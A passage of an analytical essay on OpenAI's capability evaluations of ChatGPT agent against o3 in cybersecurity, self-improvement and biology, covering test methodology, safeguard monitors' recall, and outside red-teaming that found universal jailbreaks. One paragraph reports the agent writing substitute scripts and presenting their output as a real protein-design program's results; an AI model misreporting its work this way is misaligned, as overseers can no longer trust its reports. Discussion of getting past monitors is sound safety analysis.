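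For those three weeks, the public knew only that deep research was rated Medium overall. o3-mini had the same overall rating, so people couldn't tell from it that OpenAI's models had just reached a new level in cybersecurity.

The same blog post also pointed out that OpenAI had tested o3-mini without access to deep research, then released deep research two days after publishing the results. The post argued that OpenAI should include deep research in its catastrophic-risk tests of every new model, because a user could combine the two.

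## Comparing ChatGPT agent with o3

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It can research a question across many websites, click and type in a browser, run code in a terminal, and read the user's files through connectors. OpenAI describes it as a new model "in the same family as OpenAI o3". It is unclear from this description which weights OpenAI started from, but o3 was the most closely related model with a full set of published results.

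OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in all three Tracked Categories and compared it with o3 on most of the tests. OpenAI didn't explain why it ran so many tests. In May, it had applied its verdict on o3 to o3 Operator, partly because o3 Operator had no built-in command line. ChatGPT agent has one, so OpenAI couldn't have reused that argument.

### Keeping the conditions the same

The simplest way to measure what a derived model adds is to subtract its parent's score from its own. This works only if both models get the same questions, tools and number of attempts, and if testers have removed refusals from both or from neither. Otherwise the gap in scores may come from differences in testing.

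On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o3 with a browser answered 95% correctly, and ChatGPT agent, which always has a browser, answered 91%. OpenAI had reported 49% for o3 in April, but that was without a browser, so comparing it with ChatGPT agent's score would wrongly suggest that the new model was almost twice as good. Some of the gap between 95% and 91% came from the grading, because ChatGPT agent's more thorough research sometimes exposed errors in the answer key.

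The testers' skill at drawing out a model's abilities can matter just as much. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic scored 0.21 with its Sonnet 3.6 model and 0.24 with the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for that model and ten times the 0.03 gap between the two models.

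Using the same setup for both models solves only part of this problem. If the setup is poor, both models may score badly, and the test may miss a real gain.

### A harder set of hacking challenges

OpenAI revised its CTF challenges after releasing o3. It added newer ones, balanced the types of challenge across difficulty levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or didn't test meaningful hacking skills. Models score roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so their scores can't be compared with those in earlier system cards.

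If the drop is 30–50% of the original score, o3's 59% on professional challenges would fall to between 30% and 41%. Suppose o3 scored 35% on the new set and a model derived from it scored 50%. The derived model would have gained 15 points, but an assessor who compared it with the 59% published in April would think it was nine points worse than o3 and miss a large increase in risk.

OpenAI avoided this by running o3 and o4-mini again on the new challenges. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, ChatGPT agent did about as well as both models, scoring slightly higher on the collegiate challenges and slightly lower on the high-school and professional ones. The revision also left more room to show a gain, since o3 had already solved 89% of the old high-school set.

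OpenAI focused on results without browsing, as it had for o3. This left out one of the product's main tools, but the deep research tests had suggested that a browser adds little real hacking ability. The terminal wasn't a new advantage in this test either, because OpenAI gave every model a Linux system with standard hacking tools. OpenAI also limited the product's terminal to using the network for downloading images and certain datasets.

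Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. OpenAI says it used publicly available challenges, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that OpenAI didn't disclose the datasets. The revision probably explains why GPT-5's reported CTF score of 27% is so far below o3's 59%.

### Two simulated networks

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent on the two network attacks that o3 had failed in April. The agent made 30 attempts on the online retailer's network in each of three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. It made 16 attempts per condition on the smaller network, which has only two machines.

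ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all failed on both networks without the solution code and succeeded with high accuracy when they had it. Failing 30 times in a row doesn't prove that a model can't do something, because a model that succeeded on nearly 10% of attempts would still fail 30 in a row about one time in 20.

OpenAI therefore checked how far each model got. On the retailer's network, the unaided models found the main servers but got little further. ChatGPT agent identified the web server's username more often than the others, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed repeatedly rather than breaking into the server that held the name. Given a rough plan, all three models reliably found the login page and the credentials but couldn't find a way to run their own code on the server. Since they stopped well short of the goal, a success rate anywhere near 10% is unlikely.

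On the smaller network, ChatGPT agent did slightly better than o3 without help but worse than o4-mini. With a plan, it made more progress, in some cases more reliably than the other two models. OpenAI cautions that it left out some steps because they were hard to detect automatically, so these results are only a rough guide.

OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent was about as capable as o3 in cybersecurity and, like o3, below the High threshold. Applying o3's classification without new tests would have given the same result, but OpenAI could hardly have known that in advance. Two months later, GPT-5-Codex was significantly better at hacking than GPT-5.

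The comparison would have been stronger with evidence from outside testers. Before OpenAI released o3, Pattern Labs tested its hacking ability, METR tested how well it worked alone, and Apollo Research tested whether it would scheme against its users. OpenAI reported no equivalent tests for ChatGPT agent, whose outside capability testing was all in biology.

### Self-improvement

ChatGPT agent showed no improvement over earlier models on the software engineering and AI research tasks that OpenAI uses to judge self-improvement. The strength of this evidence depends on whether each test could have detected an improvement.

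One test consists of 97 multiple-choice questions based on OpenAI's job interviews. Every model since o1 has scored about the same on it, so a model that is better at research might well do so too. OpenAI had stopped using the 18 coding questions from the same interviews because its models could answer nearly all of them. It also tested ChatGPT agent on SWE-bench Verified and the set of code changes by its own staff, but not on the freelance programming jobs it had included for o3.

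PaperBench had more room for improvement, since o3 had scored only 18% in April at replicating AI research papers. OpenAI had also cut this test from 20 papers to 10, leaving out those with large data files, so April's score wasn't a suitable comparison. On the shorter version, ChatGPT agent and o3 scored about the same, with or without a browser. Browsing didn't help even though code from the papers was available online.

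The result is believable because ChatGPT agent combines research and browsing tools, and neither obviously makes a model better at building other models. o3 was also clearly below High in this category, so a small gain that the tests missed wouldn't have changed the verdict.

### OpenAI's biology tests

A small gain mattered much more in biology, where o3 was already close to the High threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in this category.

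On the long-form questions about making biological weapons, ChatGPT agent and o3 with a browser both scored above 20% at every stage, as the helpful-only o3 had in April. Another OpenAI model graded the answers using rubrics written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI had warned in April that the test was reaching saturation, so scoring above 20% again does little to show whether the new model is more useful.

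On SecureBio's 350 unpublished questions about fixing virology experiments, the helpful-only ChatGPT agent with a browser did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%, so that baseline no longer helps tell them apart. It can also make a small gain over the parent model seem more reassuring than it should. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times on each of eight tests. On the text-only questions from a related SecureBio test, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Even if ChatGPT agent is no better than o3, it could still know more about some laboratory problems than most specialists.

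The clearest sign of a gain was on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. The helpful-only ChatGPT agent with a browser scored higher than any other model, though still below the experts' median of 42%. OpenAI had reported 43% for the helpful-only o3 with a browser in April, but it has since done more to remove contamination, and o3's corrected score is lower.

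If OpenAI had used the score it published for o3 in April, it would have found that ChatGPT agent did worse than o3, its parent model. With o3's results corrected, ChatGPT agent scored higher. The test has only 108 questions, so each is worth almost a percentage point and a narrow lead could be due to chance.

On the tacit-knowledge questions, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert but none beat the experts' consensus, the same result as for o3 in April. Browsing helped somewhat, as it had in April, when it added seven points to the score of o3's release version.

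OpenAI also asked specialists from Signature Science to test whether the model could help design new biological threats. They used a version without the final safety measures. The model was good at combining published work, but they found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. OpenAI reports that they rated none of the attempts Critical, but doesn't say whether they rated any High. For deep research, it had reported that none reached High or Critical.

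### What seven experts thought

Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours trying potentially dangerous tasks with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. Some tasks required the model to act, for example by using biological design software. Others only required it to retrieve information, help with troubleshooting or answer questions that need specialist knowledge.

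The experts put the average success rate at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They judged the model about equal to a subject-matter expert on the question-and-answer tasks. It did worse when it had to act, often because of incomplete responses and technical glitches, so those lower scores might rise once OpenAI fixed the software, without any change to the model's knowledge of biology.

The experts thought the model would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because those people already have laboratory experience and can judge its advice. It could cut days of research to minutes. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

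These ratings are useful evidence of what the model can do, but poor evidence of how much it improves on o3. OpenAI asked the experts to compare the model with others they knew, but published no o3 score from the same people on the same tasks. A 7.7 would suggest little improvement if they had given o3 a 7.5, and a large one if they had given it a 4. OpenAI could have had them use both models without telling them which was which, as it had done with outside testers who compared the safety of o3's responses to images. It tested the effect on actual novices in a separate study.

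### SecureBio's comparison

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group also tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They found that it performed at about o3's level but did better on tasks where it helps to find and combine several sources. SecureBio thought this gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to someone planning harm.

The testers worked by hand in ChatGPT, so they couldn't run every question many times. They picked "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly in no more than three of ten runs, and "control" questions, which o3 and other leading models always got right. At least one human expert had answered each of them correctly.

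| SecureBio test | What it covers | Hard | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | troubleshooting virology experiments | 15 | 10 | same as o3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | practical work with dangerous pathogens | 5 | 5 | below o3, after the product changed |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | practical work with molecules and cells | 5 | 5 | below o3, after the product changed |
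| World-Class Biology | very rare expert knowledge | 10 | none | 4 correct; o3 averaged 1.5 |

On the virology test, ChatGPT agent got the control questions right and the hard ones wrong, as o3 did. For World-Class Biology, SecureBio chose ten questions that depend mainly on searching the literature. Some had answers that appeared in only one publication, and others required facts from several.

SecureBio also gave ChatGPT agent three longer tasks. One of them, Fragment Design, requires writing code to design pieces of DNA for a common laboratory assembly method. The agent got a perfect score in nearly every run. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) later published the task with a human baseline, in which 12 experienced biologists averaged 33% with up to five hours and no AI assistance. The paper argues that precise human baselines are critical for judging how much a new model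 adds to what people can already do. This baseline shows how the agent compares with experts, but OpenAI doesn't report o3's score, which is needed to show how much the agent improved on o3.

Another task tested whether a model could get around an established control on access to pathogens. ChatGPT agent partly succeeded and avoided a mistake that earlier models tended to make. The last task required using a protein-design program. ChatGPT agent couldn't install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

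Two virologists with years of experience handling dangerous viruses then spent about ten hours trying to get hazardous help from ChatGPT agent. They found that its references were more accurate than earlier models' references, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also handle a request with many parts in a single conversation, from background knowledge to practical assistance. A person using an earlier model would have had to combine those parts themselves.

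### Four correct answers out of ten

The World-Class Biology result, which is based on ten questions, is the main numerical evidence that ChatGPT agent could do something in biology that o3 couldn't.

If ChatGPT agent were no better than o3, it would get an average of 1.5 right, or 15% per question. Suppose each question really had a 15% chance, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is then

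*C*(10, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(10−*k*)

where *C*(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten. This gives about 20% for no correct answers, 35% for one, 28% for two and 13% for three. The remaining 5% is the chance of four or more. By luck alone, a model no better than o3 would do this well about one time in 20. That is suggestive, but SecureBio ran several comparisons, and one unusual result among several is less surprising.

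The choice of questions also favoured ChatGPT agent, because SecureBio picked ones that o3 usually failed. Suppose two equally good models each know the answers to 10 out of 20 questions, with five in common. The second model would get five right out of the 10 that the first gets wrong, and so seem far better, but the first would have the same lead on the 10 that the second gets wrong.

Luck in o3's earlier runs could add to this. If o3 can answer a question 40% of the time, it still has about a 38% chance of getting three or fewer right in ten tries, which would make the question count as hard. If SecureBio calculated the average of 1.5 from the same runs it used to choose the questions, o3's true average on them is probably higher. If o3's true rate were 25% per question instead of 15%, its chance of answering four or more of the ten correctly would rise from 5% to 22%. Running o3 again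 on the ten chosen questions would remove this source of error.

There are still good reasons to believe the gain was real. SecureBio set out to test whether ChatGPT agent could answer questions that o3 couldn't, and the agent improved where one would expect from its training and tools. It didn't improve on the hard virology questions, which SecureBio had also chosen because o3 failed them. If the choice of questions explained the whole gain, ChatGPT agent should have improved on those too.

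*GPT Agent Is Standing By* reports launch figures from OpenAI that show a similar pattern. ChatGPT agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information that is hard to locate online, while o3 scored 50% and deep research 51.5%. BrowseComp measures the skill that SecureBio's literature questions rely on, though it isn't a biology test. ChatGPT agent's lead over deep research, which can also browse, suggests that browser access alone doesn't explain the result.

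This gain would be easy to miss in most of OpenAI's biology tests. ChatGPT agent would be more helpful than o3 to someone who needs facts scattered across many papers, but about equally helpful to someone who mainly needs to know how to fix a failed experiment.

### The product changed during the tests

During SecureBio's pathogen and molecular biology tests, ChatGPT agent stopped working through long sequences of web searches, reasoning and code, and began answering after a single step of reasoning that usually lasted about 15 seconds. Its scores dropped below o3's.

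The most likely explanation is that something in the product had changed, since SecureBio was using the model through ChatGPT, where OpenAI could alter the software or settings around it. The results on those 20 questions are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do when working normally. An assessor who saw only the scores might have concluded that OpenAI had made its model worse at biology.

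SecureBio noticed the fault because its testers were reading the responses. In an automated run, it could have looked like a lack of ability. Testers can guard against this by using a fixed copy of the model, recording how long it works and which tools it uses, and repeating the control questions at the end. If a model starts to fail questions it could answer the day before, the cause is probably a change in the test conditions rather than in its abilities.

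SecureBio's later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is more precise about what was tested. SecureBio had several copies of the model from different points in its development, and the report gives results for the one identified as representative of the launch version and for a helpful-only version of that copy. It also gives scores without Codex's agent software, which makes it easier to separate the model's abilities from what the product adds.

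## Treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology without proof

ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at finding and combining scattered facts about biology, and about as good at most other things. OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached High in biology, but treated it as High on SAG's recommendation.

ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product to be treated as High in biology. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. Because of ChatGPT agent's classification, OpenAI had to argue instead that its safeguards were good enough.

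### OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. It wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and this one was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI reasoned that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold.

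This argument holds even if ChatGPT agent was not much better than o3, provided that o3 was already close to the threshold and the tests were too imprecise to show which side of it the new model was on. Both conditions are plausible. OpenAI had been warning since February that its models were close. In June, it conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon. It also wrote that it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

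The choices that version 2 of the framework gives SAG don't include treating a model as High without finding that it is High. In the closest passage, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. OpenAI went further with ChatGPT agent by finishing the safeguards and making the release depend on them. The framework doesn't forbid this, and it's a sensible way to handle a close call. But OpenAI didn't say whether any of the model's scores had passed the indicative thresholds it sets in advance, so outsiders can't tell how close the call was.

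### How small gains add up

An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI was right to worry about a series of small gains. Suppose High begins at 100. OpenAI tests model A in full, and it scores 86. OpenAI then makes B from A, C from B, and so on, each 4 points more capable than the last. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 3 points, so a gap has to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant.

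| Model | True level | Gain over its parent | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | – | below High, after full tests |
| B | 90 | 4 | about the same as A, so below High |
| C | 94 | 4 | about the same as B, so below High |
| D | 98 | 4 | about the same as C, so below High |
| E | 102 | 4 | about the same as D, so below High |

Nobody in this example is careless or dishonest. A gain of 4 points is only 1.3 standard errors, and the testers would detect it about a quarter of the time. But E has crossed the threshold while keeping the verdict given to A, even though it is 16 points above A. That gap is more than five standard errors, and anyone who compared the two directly would see it.

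One way to prevent this is to compare every new model with A, the last one that OpenAI tested in full. This works only if the old results remain usable, and OpenAI changes its tests often, as it did between o3 and ChatGPT agent. Another way is to apply High safeguards to any model so close to the High threshold that tests can't show which side it is on. Under that rule, D would get the safeguards at 98, although it is below High. OpenAI did roughly this with ChatGPT agent, which may have been like D or like E.

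The example assumes that every gain is real. Small differences between models can also be noise, in which case they don't accumulate, and ChatGPT agent was no better than o3 on several biology tests. OpenAI could have shown whether the gains accumulate by publishing its models' total gain since a fixed earlier model, measured on one unchanged set of tests, but it didn't.

OpenAI's reasoning in July also conflicts with footnote 6 of its own April framework, and is the best argument against that footnote. None of the steps in the table would look like a significant increase in capability, so the footnote would let every model through.

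### What the classification required

OpenAI described the required misuse protections and security controls in an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary in the system card. SAG found the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI first worked with biosecurity experts to identify how someone might use the model to cause severe harm. Its main concern was that the model could help a novice make and use a known biological threat, which is what the High threshold covers. It also prepared for the model helping an expert do the same, which falls outside that threshold. It concluded that either person would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. If that's right, the safeguards can miss some dangerous answers as long as they stop people who keep asking.

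OpenAI then sorted biological content by risk. It trained the model to refuse any help with making weapons. On research that could serve either medicine or an attacker, the model may give general answers but no detailed, usable instructions. It can explain basic science freely. OpenAI tested this training on two sets of difficult prompts and compared the results with those of o4-mini, which it had found below High:

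| Test prompts | o4-mini, safe responses | ChatGPT agent, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Written by expert testers with relevant PhDs | 77.9% | 87.9% |
| Selected to resemble risky real traffic | 90.5% | 96.9% |

A two-stage monitor checks all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including user messages, tool use and final answers. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the flagged content is safe to show.

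| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | sample resembling real traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | deliberately hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

On the hard cases, the reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of its alarms were false. Some of these cases had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and others were borderline, so it probably catches a larger share of the dangerous content in ordinary traffic. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

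A month before the launch, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company needed "near perfection" from its safeguards. A recall of 0.838 falls far short of that, even for hard cases, so OpenAI depends on several layers of protection working together.

The layers' combined effect can be roughly estimated if an attacker's requests are as difficult as the ones in these tests and each layer fails independently. The model gives an unsafe response to 12.1% of the requests. The two stages of the monitor together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of those responses, so about 2.4% of requests get an unsafe answer. An attacker who made 100 requests would get two or three such answers, but the monitor would have blocked about ten others by then. The outcome would depend on how quickly OpenAI acted on the blocks. The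 layers aren't really independent, because a request that misleads the model may also mislead the monitor, so the true figure for determined attackers could be considerably higher.

OpenAI follows up on the blocks with account enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to make biological threats. OpenAI bans them, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk review queue, and the reviewers banned them all. This is encouraging, but people who are paid to attack the product all day should be the easiest to catch. In its framework, OpenAI suggests measuring how fast reviewers respond and how easily testers can create several accounts without detection, but it published neither result for ChatGPT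 agent.

OpenAI also set up a team to fix newly discovered weaknesses and offered rewards to selected researchers who found them. It planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted biologists more detailed answers, but still no help with weapons.

The security controls protect the model's weights, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the other safeguards. OpenAI says it limits who can access the weights, restricts what data can leave its systems, and has staff who watch for outside attacks and disloyal insiders. It doesn't explicitly say that these controls meet the framework's High standard.

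In version 2, OpenAI also lists a possible response to models that can carry out long, harmful tasks by themselves. If such a model is High in any category, OpenAI would write a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm. The card for ChatGPT agent, a product built to work alone, doesn't mention such a report or tests for that ability.

### Outside attempts to get past the safeguards

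Several groups tried to get dangerous biological help from ChatGPT agent before its release:

| Testers | What they found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experts with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | fixed each problem or decided that the content was allowed |
| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing | no specific response reported |
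| UK AISI | seven universal attacks over four rounds | fixed all seven |

The 16 experts considered 110 of their submissions unsafe. They sent in the other 69 because they thought OpenAI should look at them. In 25 of those 69, the model had been too cautious about harmless biology.

Each of the three weaknesses FAR.AI found got past some of the safeguards but not all. FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent appeared more resistant to this kind of attack than other models it had tested in a similar way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it worked, so much of the protection might fail if that monitoring did.

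AISI's results are the most worrying because OpenAI's main goal was to prevent universal attacks, which are single methods that work on many different dangerous requests. AISI had some advantages over a real attacker, since OpenAI showed it the monitor's reasoning and the text of its policies. AISI also first tested o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards, and OpenAI later reproduced the attacks in early versions of ChatGPT agent.

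OpenAI fixed the seven attacks and planned to give AISI the updated system for more testing, so the card contains no outside result on how well the last fixes worked. AISI's testing had begun in May and also covered GPT-5, and in a later update OpenAI described it as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. This is better than a single check before release, because OpenAI accepts that people may discover more universal attacks afterwards. It considers the remaining risk small enough because such attacks are hard to find, it can ban people who look for them, and it expects to fix any that become public.

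### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people with no training in biology. OpenAI first tried the method on experienced testers without backgrounds in biosafety. A contractor then recruited people with backgrounds in other scientific and technical fields.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model. For the other they also had ChatGPT agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. Graders gave partial credit for answers that were specific and complete.

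| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.6 is somewhat above medium, though OpenAI calls it large.

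OpenAI didn't publish the observed values of *d*, but we can estimate them from the table. A group's standard deviation is roughly the half-width of its confidence interval times the square root of the number of people in the group, divided by 1.96. On the abrin quiz, this gives 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it, or 22.7 for the two groups combined. Dividing the 5.8-point difference by 22.7 gives a *d* of about 0.26. On the anthrax quiz, the combined standard deviation is about 27.1, and *d* is about −0.03.

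These estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of roughly −0.17 to 0.68 for abrin and −0.48 to 0.41 for anthrax. ChatGPT agent may have made no difference, but it could also have had a medium effect on the abrin scores.

OpenAI tested whether each effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. It concluded that the agent hadn't had a large effect. P-values this high do count against a large effect, although failing to show that an effect is large isn't normally evidence that it's small. Testing instead whether each effect was less than 0.6 would have given p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The anthrax result is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large effect, while the abrin result is borderline.

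OpenAI would have needed about four times as many people, or roughly 175 in each group, to have a good chance of detecting an effect half as large. It might also have learned more from the data it had, because the group sizes suggest that most people who took one quiz without the agent took the other with it. If so, averaging the two differences cancels out any gap in ability between the groups, and the agent's average benefit was about 2.5 points.

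An average can also hide the people who benefit most. On the abrin quiz, scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it, so the agent may have helped a few people a great deal. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of people, and we can't tell without individual scores. But the experts who tried the model had worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice, who might be far from average.

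The study's largest limitation is that participants used the product with its safeguards, so they got no help when the model refused to answer or the monitor blocked a reply. The small differences could therefore mean that the model had little to add to a search engine, or that it had a lot to add but the safeguards blocked it. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by giving another group the helpful-only model. Comparing that group with the search-engine group would measure the model's raw capability, and comparing it with the product group would measure the effect of the safeguards.

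The study therefore can't show whether ChatGPT agent reached the High threshold, which applies to a model before safeguards. OpenAI used the study only as evidence about the safeguards, and called it an imperfect proxy for real conditions. But it cited the study as evidence that people were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking answers over many sessions. A 60-minute quiz can't test that, especially since OpenAI expects a real attempt to take weeks or months.

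### Was the label excessive?

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied on social media to the most familiar objection to the High label, that a model only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes him as writing that this may have been true in 2024 but is "definitely not true today". He argued that materials for biological weapons are easier to get than those for nuclear weapons, so safety depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. He wrote that without safeguards, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's.

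The published evidence supports only part of this. The experts who tried the helpful-only model rated its answers about as highly as a specialist's, but thought novices would still need laboratory skills. The novice study, the only direct comparison with search engines, found little difference, but the safeguards were on. OpenAI hasn't published a test of what novices can do with ChatGPT agent without safeguards, so Barak went further than the system card when he called the risk "very real".

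Barak's case for the safeguards is stronger because it doesn't require certainty. He admitted that he couldn't say whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". Even a one-in-five chance that the model had crossed the threshold would make it hard to justify a release without them.

A better objection is that the safeguards can block harmless work through false alarms. The rules on dual-use research also deny the public detailed help with some experiments that could lead to vaccines or drugs. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy errs on the side of refusing too much. The trusted access programme was meant to reduce this problem, but it wasn't ready at launch, so biologists faced the restrictions before it could help them. The restrictions still seem justified for a model this close to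 the threshold, particularly since OpenAI can relax any that turn out to be too strict.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence, and recommended the approach to other developers. Teran is a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Teran also asked how well the safeguards would resist attacks, how OpenAI would vet people for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect misuse and intervene. The outside tests partly answer the question about attacks, but OpenAI has published nothing about how quickly it can detect and respond to misuse.

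AI Lab Watch had already pointed out the more basic problem that version 2 sets no level of assurance for safeguards against misuse. On security, it argued that the principles were too general for anyone to judge a company's level of protection, and that the framework lacked accountability.

The results for ChatGPT agent support the complaint about misuse. In the framework, OpenAI promises to set an "efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark, for each safeguard. It published one for the topic classifier, a recall of at least 0.95, and the classifier passed with 0.960. It published none for the reasoning monitor, so readers can't tell whether the monitor's score of 0.838 passed comfortably or was a disappointing result that SAG accepted. OpenAI says it left some details out of the card because they could help attackers, which is a better reason for withholding details of an attack than for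 withholding a pass mark.

The criticism about accountability is a little too harsh, because the framework calls for independent security audits and public summaries of the important findings. But OpenAI included no audit results in the card, so readers have to take its word on security.

### Why o3 stayed below High

If ChatGPT agent was too close to the threshold to be called safely below it, the same may have been true of o3. A rule that gives High safeguards to any model too close to call would probably have covered both.

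OpenAI hasn't published any reassessment of o3's biology rating. In June 2025 it wrote that o3 remained below High, and Heidecke told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the threshold. In August, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI still described o3 as below High in biology. OpenAI has revised the o3 system card at least twice. In July 2025 it corrected some software engineering results, and in April 2026 it added tests of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Neither revision changed the biology rating, and OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production.

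One defence of the different treatment is that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at the kind of research that might help an attacker. Another is that o3 already had some of the same protection. When o3 was released, a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical risks could block its answers. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but four of 309 unsafe conversations that testers had flagged, a recall of 98.7%. This doesn't mean that o3's monitor was better than ChatGPT agent's, because the test of ChatGPT agent's monitor deliberately included cases that had fooled an earlier monitor. By June, OpenAI had also given o3 early versions of its other biological safeguards.

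The two models therefore differed less in practice than their labels suggest. But because o3 was officially below High, OpenAI never had to produce a Safeguards Report or show that its protections were sufficient.

The verdict on o3 also affected OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss's weights, because OpenAI used o3 as a stand-in for the High threshold. If it was unclear whether o3 reached High, matching o3 in biology is less reassuring than OpenAI made it sound, especially for a model that OpenAI can't monitor once people have downloaded it. OpenAI had other reasons for the release, so this doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

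### GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology too, writing that the model "remains on the cusp" of the threshold. OpenAI had argued that accumulated gains might already have taken ChatGPT agent across the threshold, but it treated GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

GPT-5 makes the verdict on o3 look stranger still. SecureBio compared the two and found them about equally capable in biology:

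| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% |

These are averages over ten runs of the reasoning version of GPT-5, with its normal safety training. The helpful-only versions of the two models were also broadly similar in SecureBio's longer tasks and manual testing. o3 still had the highest score on OpenAI's own tacit-knowledge questions. So OpenAI applied High safeguards to a model that was no better at biology than o3, while leaving o3 below High. The label must no longer have depended only on what a model could do. OpenAI was also using it to prepare for later models, and GPT-5-Codex received the same protections a month later.

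By 2026, OpenAI was applying the label much more widely. GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model it treated as High, and OpenAI still used the word "treating" when it gave the label to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences. On a private test based on real laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Both have the same label as GPT-5, which OpenAI had described as only on the cusp. The label shows which safeguards a model needs, but it no longer gives much idea of how capable the model is.

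## Later Codex models and the first High rating in cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. It came out about 11 weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and seven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI published new test results for all three in every Tracked Category, which it hadn't done for codex-1 or GPT-5-Codex.

OpenAI didn't explain the change. The most likely reason is that its coding models were getting close to the cybersecurity threshold. When it released each of the first two, it predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

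### What OpenAI tested again

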